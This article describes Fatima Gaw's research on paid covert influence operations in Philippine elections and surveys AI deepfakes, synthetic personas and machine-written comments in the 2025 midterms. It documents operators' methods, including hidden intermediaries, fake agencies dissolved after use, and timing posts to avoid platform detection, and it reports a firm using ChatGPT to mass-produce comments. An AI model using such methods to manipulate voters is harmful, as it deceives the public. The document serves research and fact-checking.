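# Fatima Gaw on AI-generated content and deepfakes in the 2025 Philippine midterm elections

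## Fatima Gaw and the 2025 Philippine midterm campaign

Fatima Gaw is a Filipino media researcher who studies political campaigning on social media, especially the paid work that candidates hide. She is a doctoral candidate at Northwestern University and previously taught at the University of the Philippines. Most of her research on campaigning concerns the 2022 Philippine national election. Filipinos voted again on 12 May 2025, in midterm elections for half the Senate, the House of Representatives and thousands of local offices. By then, ordinary campaign workers and their supporters could make convincing fakes with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request.

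Gaw's studies describe a trade, including who hires whom, who makes the material, how it spreads and why outsiders struggle to trace it. The evidence on how much AI changed that trade in 2025 comes mostly from fact-checkers and reporters.

### Research career

Gaw studied broadcast communication at the University of the Philippines and earned a master's in digital communication and culture at the University of Sydney. By 2021 she was an assistant professor of communication research at the University of the Philippines Diliman. That October, she and her colleague Jon Benedik Bunquin launched the Digital Public Pulse, a project to track online discussion of the coming election. According to Rappler (2021), a Philippine news site that partnered with the project on its Facebook component, the team planned to map the connections between users, analyse the content of public posts, and study how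 people talked when seeking political influence. Gaw expected the election to be unlike any before it because the pandemic had made voters rely so heavily on media for political information.

The researchers gathered public data from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube between May 2021 and May 2022. They found that influencers and content creators had become the new agenda-setters, according to Rappler's *Non-traditional actors overtake mainstream media in election discourse online* (2022). News organisations were still prominent but mostly reached people who already followed the news. On YouTube, partisan video bloggers mixed support for Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr., who won the presidency, with false claims about his family's past. On Facebook, pro-Marcos posts appeared in less obvious places, such as meme pages, community groups and groups for trading second-hand goods, where people have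 no particular reason to be on guard against campaign material. The team called such accounts a "gray area".

The project also looked at "kalye surveys", informal street polls (*kalye* is Tagalog for street) that circulated online as signs of a candidate's popularity. Their questioning was arbitrary and inconsistent, so they provided no sound data for the sweeping claims based on them.

These findings show which accounts were prominent in the online conversation, but not how many voters changed their minds. The researchers warned that their early results were "not a dipstick of public opinion", as BusinessWorld's *Yellow Pad* (2022) reported. The final report came out on 17 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the project describes online campaigning just before generative AI became a mass-market product.

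At Northwestern, Gaw joined the doctoral programme in Media, Technology and Society, where she works with Erik Nisbet, a scholar of political communication. She studies how platforms and media systems shape politics, particularly in the Global South. She continued to research the 2022 election but shifted her focus from the visible conversation to the money behind it. Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (2023) examined paid influencers in *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections*, written for Internews, a non-profit that supports news media. Two journal articles followed in 2025. The Center for Communication & Public Policy, her research centre at Northwestern, also lists her as co-author of an article comparing domestic influence operations in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand.

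### The 2025 vote

Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term, with midterm elections halfway through. The campaign for national posts opened on 11 February 2025. According to *Midterm Outlooks* (2025), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, around 70 million registered voters could choose candidates for 18,280 seats. The 12 open Senate seats, half of that chamber, drew most of the national attention because they had become a contest between two families.

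The Marcos and Duterte families ran together in 2022. Marcos, the son of the dictator who ruled until 1986, won the presidency, and Sara Duterte, the daughter of outgoing president Rodrigo Duterte, won the vice-presidency. Their alliance then collapsed, and on 5 February 2025 the House of Representatives impeached Sara Duterte over accusations that included misusing public funds and threatening the president's life. The Senate tries impeachments, and a conviction requires the votes of two-thirds of its 24 members. The senators elected in May therefore stood to judge her, which gave both camps an unusually concrete reason to care about each seat.

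On 11 March, police in Manila arrested Rodrigo Duterte on a warrant from the International Criminal Court, which accuses him of crimes against humanity in a war on drugs that killed thousands. He was in The Hague within a day or so. He stayed on the ballot for mayor of Davao, his family's home city, and won while in detention.

Neither the Marcos nor the Duterte family clearly won the Senate election. Marcos's slate took six of the twelve seats. Three went to Duterte loyalists, including Christopher "Bong" Go, who came first nationally, and two went to Bam Aquino and Francis Pangilinan of the liberal opposition. The last went to Imee Marcos, the president's sister, who had left his slate during the campaign and ran with Sara Duterte's endorsement. Sara Duterte had also endorsed Camille Villar, one of the six winners on the Marcos slate, so each side's total depends on how Villar and Imee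 Marcos are counted. An impeachment and the arrest of a former president in the same few months would make it very hard to attribute any part of this result to a particular kind of video.

Both camps already had experience manipulating opinion online. The Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, a case study of the midterms, traces the practice to Rodrigo Duterte's 2016 presidential run. The Oxford Internet Institute estimated that his social media campaign cost about $200,000. Once in office, Duterte gave his top propagandists government posts, and politicians of other parties built their own operations.

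In an earlier paper on the 2022 election and its aftermath for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, Gaw and the political scientist Aries Arugay observed that influencers keep working after the vote. Some defend the policies of the politicians they supported, and some spread disinformation about those politicians' adversaries. Others turn on influencers who used to be their allies because their clients have fallen out. The Marcos–Duterte split created the conditions for this kind of infighting.

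### Influence operations, deepfakes and other fakes

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape political opinion by manipulative or inauthentic means. In *Influence Operations as Brokerage*, Gaw, Agonos and colleagues (2025) stress that these operations hide their funders and workers, and that during elections they are separate, at least formally, from the official campaign. The content need not be false. If a hundred hired accounts posed as ordinary fans of a senator and posted a true, flattering story about her, that would still be an influence operation.

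Who organised a piece of content is a separate question from how it was made. An influence operation can run for years on hired commenters and edited photographs without using AI, and a teenager with a free app can make an AI fake of a candidate without anyone ordering it. Counts of AI fakes and studies of influence operations overlap, but neither can substitute for the other, and discussions of the 2025 campaign can easily confuse the two.

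A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The best-known Philippine example before the midterms was an audio clip that circulated in April 2024, in which President Marcos appeared to direct the armed forces to act against China, with which the Philippines has a long dispute over parts of the South China Sea. Zagrusvon (2025), in a dissertation on the incident for Auckland University of Technology, describes fabricated audio laid over imagery of the disputed sea. The faker didn't need to animate the president's face, so suspicious viewers couldn't check for many of the signs of a fake, such as lips that don't match the words.

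The Presidential Communications Office quickly identified the recording as fake, and the authorities treated it as a matter of national security. If a foreign government or a local commander had believed the order, even briefly, the consequences could have been serious. It is less clear who made the recording. Fulcrum's *Artificial Intelligence is Intensifying South China Sea Disputes in the Philippines*, an analysis on a Southeast Asian affairs site, attributes it to foreign actors based on a later investigation. It also dates the incident to July 2024, three months later than Zagrusvon does.

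The recording was unrelated to any election, but it shaped expectations of the 2025 midterms. In *Voters' digital literacy crucial to 2025 elections*, Inosante (2024) reported experts' fears that similar material would target voters. The same article shows that much of the faking at the time was ordinary fraud, with scammers using the likenesses of journalists, doctors, politicians and influencers to sell sham products and cryptocurrency schemes.

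Another producer, the YouTube channel PH TV, combined AI with conventional video and audio editing to depict American military action in the disputed waters, according to Fulcrum. The channel labelled such content "entertainment", yet many viewers seemed to take it as fact, judging partly by their comments. Comments are a weak measure of belief, because viewers who dismiss a video and scroll on leave none. Still, they suggest that a disclaimer does not reach every viewer.

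A cheapfake, or shallowfake, is a fake made without AI, such as a cropped photograph, two sentences of a speech spliced together, or an old video with a false caption. Cheapfakes cost little and take little skill to make, and they can look entirely real because they often use genuine footage. Two days before the vote, Gonzales and Chua (2025) reported in *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race* that cheapfakes still outnumbered deepfakes among the altered material that fact-checkers flagged.

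A synthetic persona is an invented person, generated by AI, who speaks on camera or posts as if real. In a clear Philippine case from June 2025, a month after the vote, allies of Sara Duterte shared a viral video in which two AI-generated schoolboys called her impeachment trial politically motivated and selective. Claire Castro, the presidential palace's press officer, attacked the politicians who had spread the clip.

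Fortune (2025) calls the schoolboy video a deepfake, as people often do in everyday usage. The narrower term is still useful because the two kinds of fake require different checks. The president's office can deny a fake recording of the president, but nobody can issue a denial on behalf of an invented schoolboy, and many real people may hold the opinion he voices. The video misrepresents who is speaking and, by implication, how much spontaneous support the opinion has. That makes it similar to astroturfing, the practice of making organised messages look like spontaneous public support, which Gaw's research had documented among human workers in 2022.

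### Gaw's public record on AI

Gaw has made no known public statement about deepfakes, AI-generated videos or synthetic personas in the 2025 campaign. Her work from around that time covers related subjects.

*Covert political campaigning* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2025), the first of her two 2025 articles, appeared online in January, a month before the campaign opened. It maps the influencers who promoted candidates in 2022 without disclosing their ties to them. The words "deep fakes" occur once, next to fake news and memes, in a list of manipulation techniques drawn from earlier scholarship. The article reports no findings about deepfakes.

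The article on brokerage is more relevant, though it does not discuss generative AI either. Gaw and three co-authors submitted it in July 2024, and its 22 interviews are with people who did paid work in influence operations, mainly for the 2022 campaign. Near the end, citing earlier research by others, they say that automation such as bots is widespread, but that operations in countries like the Philippines employ low-skilled, low-cost people because their conversations seem more organic and authentic.

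That remark is about bots and the labour market of 2022, not generative AI. If campaigns hire people because they sound real, AI would have to sound at least as real, or cost much less, to displace them. Generative AI narrows the difference between people and bots, because a language model can write varied, personal-sounding posts that a simple bot cannot. Gaw has not published a view on whether it will displace the people campaigns hire.

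Gaw's only known press interview from the months after the vote was about TikTok fan accounts devoted to a former mayor and did not cover AI. Hanopol, Caling and Taruc (2025) interviewed her for *'À la carte' influence operations*, published by the fact-checking newsroom VERA Files. Her centre at Northwestern studies AI, but other people lead the projects it has publicised, and those projects cover other subjects. Mowafak Allaham leads one that tests language models as detectors of climate misinformation. Chloe Mortenson leads another that compares the conceptions of democracy in such models, according to the Center for Communication & Public Policy's *CCPP Team Presents New Paper on AI and Democracy at SPSA 2026* (2026).

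## How paid influence operations work in Gaw's research

Gaw's account of paid campaigning is based on two sets of interviews about the 2022 election and a large computational screening of social media accounts. For the first set, which appears in both the 2023 Internews report and *Covert political campaigning*, Gaw and colleagues interviewed 11 influencers, five campaign managers or staff, and five consultants, one of whom ran a small team of trolls. Trolls here are paid workers who post from fake accounts or make attack material. For *Influence Operations as Brokerage*, they interviewed another 22 people, eight who led operations and 14 who staffed them.

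Only 16% of the people the influencer team invited agreed to an interview, and some withdrew after reading the consent form. The brokerage team relied on six fieldworkers with contacts in marketing, governance and outsourcing. It conducted 27 interviews and kept the 22 in which it could confirm that the person had received regular pay. Both studies therefore cover only people who were willing to talk, and neither team could check much of what they said against documents.

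### Who pays and who recruits

Politicians and their backers, who include political dynasties, religious organisations and business tycoons, fund the operations through an intermediary. The intermediary acts for the politician and appoints a lead, usually an independent consultant or someone from an outside agency. The lead plans the strategy, reports results to the intermediary and manages a small team of content creators, troll managers, trolls and data analysts. For extra work, the team hires graphic artists, video editors or micro-influencers (people with roughly 10,000 to 50,000 followers) by the job. The staff do not deal directly with the client.

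Leads need political contacts and some knowledge of public relations. Staff mostly need to know how to use social media, spreadsheets and messaging apps, and they get the work through friends and relatives. One troll told Gaw and colleagues that a friend gave them the name of a dummy account, which then sent instructions about the work and pay. Staff don't have to share the client's politics. The same team may serve several candidates at once, in national and local races, and lend workers from one campaign to another.

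The troll leader in the Internews report entered the business in much the same way. A friend in the media asked him to form a team, and he recruited four or five creatives who worked separately and knew only him. They made memes and attack videos and handed them to a middleman, who arranged the posting. The leader never learned who was paying. He found this reassuring: "even if they find my team, no one else will get caught."

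### How campaigns choose and price influencers

Influencers work more publicly. According to *Covert political campaigning*, campaigns ask them to share official messages, make their own material about the candidate, disparage rivals, rebut claims, comment on issues and exaggerate successes or failures. Campaigns choose them for their talent for attack as well as their follower numbers. One consultant told Gaw and colleagues that commercial brands mostly want praise, while political clients need praise and aggression equally.

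Campaigns often hire smaller influencers on trial, paying per post and keeping those whose posts catch on. Famous influencers may get a retainer, a regular payment regardless of how many posts they make. There is no standard rate, and offers rose as the vote approached. One influencer turned down PhP 25,000 at the start of the election period, then PhP 50,000, and finally PhP 250,000 in the last two months. Influencers also charge more to change sides. An informant described negotiating with a well-known influencer inside a Ferris wheel at a shopping mall. The influencer agreed to stop attacking a politician and start praising them in exchange for PhP 500,000 a month and luxury vehicles.

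The prices below come from individual informants. The price for fake accounts is from the brokerage study, and the rest are from the Internews report.

| What the campaign bought in 2022 | Reported price (PhP) |
|---|---|
| 500 fake accounts | 100,000 |
| 40 short videos or similar items from a troll team, per month | 20,000 |
| One post by a TikTok influencer | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| A famous influencer's change of sides, per month | 500,000, plus vehicles |
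| One short video by a particularly sought-after influencer | 3 million |

The troll team's rate works out at PhP 500 an item, so the most expensive video on this list cost 6,000 times as much as one of the team's items. These figures are anecdotal, and people probably remembered the extremes. But the consultant who paid PhP 3 million thought the video's engagement was worth the price. Most of the fee was for the influencer's audience rather than the footage.

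The two studies give somewhat different impressions of what the money produced. Informants in the brokerage study stressed positive campaigning, such as promoting a candidate's achievements, making the candidate relatable and occasionally inventing a myth. One strategist's team presented a client who looked like former president Manuel Quezon as his reincarnation. ("I know it's stupid but you have to do it right?") The influencer study found plenty of demand for hostility. People may prefer to emphasize the kinder side of their own work, but the samples also cover different jobs, so both accounts could be accurate.

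### How the link to the candidate disappears

Influencers repeat the official campaign's message without tagging the candidate, and the candidate doesn't acknowledge them. They generally work without a written contract. One consultant described a deal whose only paper trail was a chat group on Viber, a messaging app. The client can do without a contract because the posts are public, so anyone can see whether the influencer has delivered. Exposure would also damage both sides, because the influencer would look bought and the campaign would have to explain the spending.

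Workers behind the scenes have more varied terms. Those hired by an official campaign or outside agency may sign a temporary contract and receive a salary by bank transfer under an innocuous job title. Those who work through other intermediaries usually sign nothing. One strategist told Gaw and colleagues that operators set up a fake agency for sensitive work, such as character assassination, and dissolve it when the job is over. An investigator who traced the work to that agency would find it dissolved and would still be at least one intermediary away from the politician.

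### How the researchers counted accounts

Because payments leave little trace, the influencer team looked for suspicious patterns in public posts. It collected election material from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok between October 2021, when candidates filed their papers, and election day in May 2022. It kept accounts large enough to qualify for the platforms' payment schemes (at least 1,000 subscribers on YouTube or 10,000 followers elsewhere) and removed news organisations, politicians and other institutions. That left 44,530 influencer accounts.

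The researchers then scored each account on up to 18 indicators in three groups:

- Network indicators measure an account's position among other accounts, including how strongly it is connected to them and whether it shares the same material.
- Behavioural indicators pick up habits such as posting a link almost simultaneously with other users, or repeating the same text.
- Content indicators count words associated with partisanship, attacks on institutions, prejudice, conspiracy claims and self-description as an "independent" source.

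The team rescaled every indicator to run from 0 to 1, averaged the indicators within each group and added the three averages, so the highest possible score was 3. An account made the list if its score was an upper outlier for its platform, meaning well above most scores there. They dropped accounts with fewer than four posts.

Gaw and colleagues flagged 1,425 accounts this way, about 3% of the total. They list 584 on YouTube, 544 on TikTok, 207 on Facebook and 89 on Twitter, which adds up to 1,424 rather than 1,425. They flagged almost 13% of the TikTok accounts that discussed the election and only about 1% of those on Facebook.

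The number could easily overstate how many influencers were paid. An outlier rule flags unusual accounts whether or not anyone paid them, and a very active volunteer can look much like an employee. The threshold was also low on YouTube, where an account needed a score of only 0.07 to be flagged, compared with 0.28 on TikTok. YouTube supplied more of the flagged accounts than any other platform, but in the Internews report, Gaw and colleagues acknowledge that its scores show little evidence of manipulation. One influencer may also run several accounts, and the team put the number of distinct influencers at 584 or more.

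The method probably also missed some paid influencers. It excluded accounts below the follower thresholds, which rules out most trolls and the very small influencers whom campaigns favoured in 2019. The software could analyse titles, captions and hashtags but not the videos themselves, a serious gap on YouTube and TikTok. The study covered only the presidential and vice-presidential races. An operator using a tactic outside the 18 indicators could have escaped detection. The interviews partly validated the list, but without payment records nobody can calculate how many of the 1,425 were paid or how many paid influencers are missing. The authors call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive".

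### Seven types of influencer

To see how the flagged accounts differed, the team used K-means clustering, a method that sorts items into groups with similar scores, and then read through profiles and posts. It arrived at seven types:

- "Amateur" commentators explain politics as ordinary people chatting with their followers. Single posts look like fair opinion, and the bias shows only across many of them.
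- Hyper-partisan influencers circulate the unofficial party line and defend the candidate against criticism.
- "Stan" (fan) accounts treat a politician as an idol, with montages of speeches, jokes and family moments.
- Trending influencers attach candidates to popular songs, dances and Korean drama references.
- Alternative news and entertainment accounts borrow the look of journalism, often with words like "Daily" or "Headline" in their names.
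- Mainstream popular influencers fold an endorsement into an established personal brand.
- Polarising influencers rally committed supporters and attack the other side, including its voters.

A fact-checker would often find nothing to correct in such posts. For example, a montage of a candidate hugging his children may be genuine.

### What the campaign cost

The researchers estimated the cost by multiplying the number of posts by a price per post. To set the price, they obtained rates for about 300 influencers who worked with commercial brands and fitted a curve relating price to follower numbers. TikTok had the lowest rates, so they applied those to all four platforms to keep the estimate conservative.

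They calculated the cost in two ways. The pay-per-post version counts a fee for every post over the seven months. The retainer version assumes that prominent influencers receive a fixed fee, so it ranks accounts by total cost and caps the most expensive quarter at the cost of the account at the 75th percentile.

| Platform | Average posts per account | Average price per post (PhP) | Pay-per-post total (PhP million) | Total with retainers (PhP million) |
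|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 252 | 14,752 | 939.4 | 311.4 |
| YouTube | 51 | 16,337 | 460.6 | 213.5 |
| TikTok | 15 | 12,412 | 94.3 | 47.5 |
| Twitter | 57 | 10,328 | 42.2 | 25.7 |
| All four | | | about 1,500 | about 600 |

Gaw and colleagues put the totals at $27 million and $10.9 million. The higher total is a little over PhP 1 million per account.

Calculating the Facebook total from the averages gives about PhP 770 million (207 accounts × 252 posts × PhP 14,752), well short of PhP 939 million. The gap is not necessarily an error, because the model prices each account according to its own following. If the accounts with more followers also posted more, the true sum would exceed the product of the averages.

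Facebook accounts for more than 60% of the higher total because its influencers posted so often. The retainer cap cuts the Facebook figure by two-thirds, so the estimate depends heavily on a few large, busy accounts and on a guess about how campaigns paid them. The researchers had no data on how many influencers were on retainers, and in the Internews report they describe the lower total as a what-if scenario. Gaw and Arugay (2024) instead describe the cap as applying to influencers with more than 500,000 followers, and Fulcrum's adaptation of their article, *Like, Subscribe and Vote*, repeats that version. The original report is the better source on the cap because it explains it more fully.

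Both totals are estimates of the value of labour, not records of payments. The model prices every post, including those by people who may have campaigned for free, which pushes the estimate above actual spending. It also uses the cheapest platform's rates and leaves out trolls, local races and any premium for political risk, which pushes the estimate down. Because the sizes of these errors are unknown, the range of PhP 600 million to 1.5 billion is best read as an order of magnitude.

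Even so, the retainer total is large compared with what candidates declared. The team divided it by the candidate each account supported, assigning PhP 351 million to Marcos and PhP 135 million to his main rival, Leni Robredo. Marcos declared PhP 623 million for his entire campaign. The team calls this split crude, because an account's support for a politician doesn't prove that the politician paid for it. But if even half of the Marcos figure were real spending, that half would equal more than a quarter of the amount he declared.

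### What makes these operators brokers

*Influence Operations as Brokerage* links this trade to political brokerage, an older feature of Philippine politics. A broker is a go-between who supplies politicians with votes or support in return for money or favours. Traditionally, this might be a village leader who knows which families need help and can bring them to the polls, or a consultant who negotiates between political camps. Gaw and colleagues argue that influence operations do a similar job online but differ from older brokers in four ways.

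Paid influence operators work in organisations with specialised roles and routines, so a new client can hire an almost ready-made team. They can manufacture a candidate's reputation, whereas a village leader has to work with what people already know about the candidate. They can also build relationships at scale by using data on what people discuss and share to tailor messages to many online communities. They obscure who is accountable, because voters usually know whom a local broker works for but can't identify the people behind a fake account.

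Operators mainly sell the appearance of popularity. One strategist compared them to "guarantors" who promise an agreed number of likes, shares and comments. Some of the support becomes real because teams also encourage genuine supporters to post, sometimes by giving them "care packages" of food, money or T-shirts. Operators are paid, and influencers may also negotiate a bonus or favour if the client wins. Gaw and Arugay also list political appointments among the possible rewards.

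The comparison with brokers explains why the business survives between elections and why one team can serve rival politicians. It fits less well for results, because a village broker's client can roughly check the promised votes against the local count, while an influence operation gives its client engagement figures that it helped to fake. The informants also have a commercial interest in believing that their work persuades voters. The interviews are evidence that politicians buy this service, but they don't measure how many votes it brings them.

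The pattern may not hold elsewhere, either. *Towards the Comparative Study of Domestic Influence Operations*, a three-country comparison that Gaw co-authored with Ruijgrok, Berenschot and others, draws on 78 interviews and links the differences between the countries to their politics.

### Which costs AI could lower

Gaw's studies describe a system in which people did nearly all of this work by hand. The ways generative AI could change that system are inferred from the studies' findings, and Gaw has not argued for them.

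AI's clearest savings are in producing content. Teams paid people to write comments, edit clips and adapt one message for many audiences, and AI can now do much of that. It can also help create fake personas. A troll manager in the brokerage study built personas from the names and photographs of people he knew, which took time and risked someone recognising a face. An image generator can create a face that belongs to no real person, and a language model can give the persona a life story and a way of talking.

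But production was already cheap. The troll team's PhP 20,000 a month is 4% of what the influencer in the Ferris wheel received. Even if AI had made the videos free, a campaign paying for both would have saved little. AI could make more difference to a local candidate with little money, or to an operation that wanted thousands of variations instead of the 40 it made before. Even with better writing, the troll manager would still have to register accounts with SIM cards and space them out over the day so that Facebook wouldn't catch him.

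AI has no obvious way to replace the expensive parts of these operations. An influencer's change of sides is valuable because followers have spent years getting to know that person. A lead gets work through relationships with politicians and their intermediaries, who have to trust the lead to keep quiet. Prices and methods may have changed since 2022. *Chasing the Wind?* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026) examines the operations in the midterms. Lanuza also co-authored the influencer study with Gaw.

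It is less clear what AI can and can't replace when an account has no recognisable owner. People follow a stan account for the politician and a meme page for the jokes, and may never wonder who runs it. An operator could use AI to produce material for such an account and build a real audience without paying an influencer.

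## AI-generated content in the campaign and how much it changed

The best count of faked media in the 2025 campaign comes from Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine newsrooms, universities and civic groups that checks election claims. Its partners identified 35 distinct altered claims between 11 February, when the campaign for national posts opened, and 10 May, two days before the vote. Gonzales and Chua, who help run the coalition, classed 11 of them as likely deepfakes and the other 24 as cheapfakes. Ten of the likely deepfakes had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video, so at least eight had both.

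These figures cover only the claims fact-checkers selected, so they don't measure what voters saw. A fake that circulates only in private chat groups may never reach a fact-checker. Each distinct claim also counts once, however many people saw it, so the 11 deepfakes could have had a larger total audience than the 24 cheapfakes or a much smaller one. The cheapfakes were altered clips, doctored images and fabricated posts, so the count probably leaves out genuine pictures with false captions, such as the photographs of protests abroad that circulated as rallies for Rodrigo Duterte. Including those would make AI's share smaller than a third.

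Some of the 11 had little to do with the election. Gonzales and Chua describe seven with political content. Others used the faces of newsreaders, tycoons and President Marcos to promote scams or dubious products.

### Impersonations and an invented supporter

One of the last deepfakes before the vote showed the first lady, Liza Araneta-Marcos, dancing in a campaign video for Duterte's Senate candidates, her husband's rivals. Its maker used a single photo she had posted on Facebook, which showed her with a Philippine-made bag on a street in Rome during her trip to Pope Francis's funeral. Some viewers may have taken the video as a joke, but mocking her would also have helped the Duterte side.

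Another fake used manipulated audio to make Sara Duterte appear to give a speech in Mandarin after her father's arrest. Opponents often portray the Duterte camp as aligned with China, so the maker may have wanted to embarrass her, but Gonzales and Chua do not identify who made it or why. A third made it appear that the American basketball player LeBron James had commented on the arrest.

Two others were potentially more dangerous because they linked candidates from Makabayan, a left-wing bloc, to communist rebels. One presented dancing nominees for party-list seats in the House as recruiters for the New People's Army, and the other showed Representative France Castro and the lawyer Renee Co carrying weapons among supposed insurgents. This kind of accusation, which Filipinos call red-tagging, can expose people to violence.

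The campaign's clearest AI-generated persona was a Caucasian-looking figure, made with a tool called Pippit, who endorsed Apollo Quiboloy in a Facebook video. Quiboloy, a detained religious leader, was running for the Senate with Duterte's backing. Gonzales and Chua identify invented foreign support like this as one way the fakes influenced voters.

Some of the cruellest material needed no AI. Sheerah Escudero lost her brother Ephraim in 2017, at the height of Duterte's drug war. On 15 March 2025, the broadcaster News5 showed her holding a portrait in a report on victims' families. Three days later, a TikTok video showed the same scene with a different man's picture in her hands, alongside a clip of that man complaining that she had told people he was dead. The news agency AFP found that the broadcast had been edited. Its findings, which appear in Tsek.ph's *Altered news report falsely claims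 victim of Duterte’s drug crackdown still alive*, do not mention AI. The man claimed to be Escudero's former boyfriend and drew millions of views, according to *Rewriting reality* (2025), a review of the year by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism. Strangers called Escudero a liar and a drug addict, and some wrote that she deserved to die.

Some campaign cheapfakes were just as simple. The television host Vice Ganda endorsed the Senate candidate Benhur Abalos, and fakers reworked that endorsement into videos backing 12 of Abalos's rivals.

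### Machine-written comments

AI-written text is harder to count than video because a ten-word comment looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. The best evidence comes from the company whose software produced the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and linked to Comm&Sense Inc., a marketing firm in the Philippines.

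The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about politics, especially about President Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long, in English or Taglish, a mix of English and Tagalog. They also used it to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the operation, probably for their current client and future ones.

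The comments generally praised Marcos or criticised Sara Duterte, sometimes calling her "Princess Fiona". On TikTok, the operators ran five channels that began posting in mid-February, around the time the campaign opened. The channels posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of accounts with few or no followers posted the comments. On Facebook, accounts that typically had no friends replied to reports by mainstream news outlets.

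OpenAI found thousands of comments, but most of those it identified online had drawn no reaction, and none had reached ten replies, likes or shares. The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and their videos drew from under 100 views to more than a million, though the fake commenting makes those figures suspect. OpenAI placed the operation in the second category on a six-point scale of impact, for activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people spread the content.

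Likes are an imperfect measure of the operation's effect, because the operators wanted to flood comment sections. Readers can think that everyone supports the president without liking any of the comments. But under one ABS-CBN News post, the operation wrote several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments, too few to change the overall impression much.

AI may also have saved less work than the volume of comments suggests. If a person took a minute to write each comment, 3,000 comments would take 50 hours, a little more than a week's work for one employee. The operators still needed accounts to post from. One buyer in Gaw's 2022 research paid about PhP 200 per account.

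OpenAI did not name the client or tie the comments to any candidate in the midterms. The Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* reported that the firm, based in Makati, Metro Manila, had not answered a request for comment. If OpenAI's attribution is right, the business closely resembles those in Gaw's research. The accounts also produced ordinary marketing material, which OpenAI considered consistent with a public relations firm serving several clients.

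### Tributes to Duterte

AI images of tributes to Rodrigo Duterte drew far larger numbers. In *‘Babification, tribute art’*, an investigation for the fact-checking site PressOne.PH, Allauigan (2026) traced a network of Facebook pages that began filling news feeds around his arrest in March 2025. The second part, *Soft imagery, alternate realities* (2026), counts 77 posts of AI "tribute art", which peaked in May. The captions described the pictured objects as real works that ordinary Filipinos had made from coconut shells or recycled materials, or as gifts from admirers in the Netherlands, Japan and Arab countries.

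| Date in 2025 | Supposed tribute | Likes | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | "Coconut art" | 201,000 | 5,200 |
| 5 May | "Shell art" | 290,000 | 8,400 |
| 6 May | "Coconut art" on another page | 239,000 | 7,400 |
| 13–14 May | Two posts about "Netherland People" | 278,000 together | 10,000 together |

The first three appeared in the ten days before the vote, while Duterte was a candidate for mayor of Davao. Many of the likes may be fake. Allauigan found signs of automated posting and artificial amplification, with pages often publishing identical images within minutes. But even if only a tenth of the shell image's likes were genuine, it would still have 29,000, while no comment in the Comm&Sense case had more than single figures.

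A picture of an imaginary sculpture is not a deepfake in the usual sense because it doesn't make anyone appear to say or do anything. A count of deepfakes can therefore leave out what may have been the most popular AI material of the campaign. Gonzales and Chua mention none of these images. The pages' style resembles that of the "stan" accounts in Gaw's study of 2022, but here fact-checkers had something to correct because the tributes did not exist. One page, Duterte News Info, labelled 31 of its 34 posts as AI-generated entertainment.

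### After the vote

From mid-May 2025, pages in the network moved on to videos of Rodrigo and Sara Duterte as toddlers. Allauigan counted nearly 130 of them and compared them with the *gemoy* ("cuddly") campaign that softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general, in Indonesia's 2024 election. The first videos supported calls to bring Rodrigo home from The Hague. Later ones promoted Sara, who is running for president in 2028, and some mocked her rivals. One shows her as a baby performing witchcraft on a puppet of Marcos.

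A video of AI-generated schoolboys defending Sara Duterte against impeachment also belongs to this later period. VERA Files' *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment ‘selective justice’ is AI-GENERATED* (2025) documents that it first appeared on 14 June with an #AI hashtag and a watermark from Veo, Google's video generator. Senator Ronald dela Rosa shared it and praised the boys for understanding events. Davao's mayor, Sara's brother Sebastian Duterte, took it as proof that the young did not support the "liberals". When fact-checkers reported that the video was AI-generated, dela Rosa replied that he agreed with the boys' point anyway. Sara Duterte saw no problem with sharing an AI video in her support as long as nobody turned it into a business.

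AFP's *AI fakes duel over VP Duterte impeachment in Philippines* (2025), published in The Peninsula, traced the video of the schoolboys to the anonymous administrator of a Facebook page called Ay Grabe, who said the opinions came from real students. Allauigan lists a page of the same name, with 723,000 followers, among the pro-Duterte content mills. AFP also interviewed Bernard Senocip, who made a rival video of an elderly fish seller scolding senators for protecting the vice-president. The eight-second clip took him about five minutes to make and drew millions of views.

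Neither video is evidence of how AI affected the campaign, because both came out a month after the vote and the tools were improving quickly. Dominic Ligot, founder of Data and AI Ethics PH, told AFP that the newest version of Veo produced smoother, more realistic motion than earlier video models.

### Old methods at higher speed

Regine Cabato, the journalist who wrote the Influence Industry Project's case study of the midterms, found that political influence worked much as it had in earlier elections. Influencers' pages spread a message, and trolls and real supporters passed it on. In her view, AI sped up this work by producing deepfakes and customised text.

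She also describes a return to cruder methods. In 2019 a troll farm employee told her that platform crackdowns had forced workers to personalise their messages and make fake accounts look like real people's. By 2025 she saw more generic, copy-pasted campaigns, which she connects to the platforms' declining interest in stopping them. After Duterte's arrest, for example, the news site Philstar.com found about 200 Facebook accounts taking part in a copy-and-paste campaign that called the arrest a kidnapping, according to PCIJ.

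Those copied posts are some evidence against the idea that AI had transformed the trade. A language model can reword a message hundreds of times at almost no cost, so identical text suggests that many operators had not adopted the tools or saw no need to use them. Weak enforcement would explain the return to old tactics even if AI played no part.

*Imperfect Allies*, a midterm report by the Sigla Research Center, a Philippine non-profit that studies disinformation, also found that campaign narratives gained traction "primarily due to their wide distribution rather than their content" (quoted in Angelo, *The Influencer as Journalist*). The researchers found local influencer organisations brokering deals between candidates and influencers. They identified two nationally viral deepfakes, both from 2024: the fake order to attack China and the "polvoron" video, in which Marcos appeared to take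 cocaine. The drug accusation carried over into the campaign period, when Duterte's supporters backed it up with AI-generated clips, parody jingles and memes, according to PressOne.PH's *Disinformation drives 2025 midterm election narratives*.

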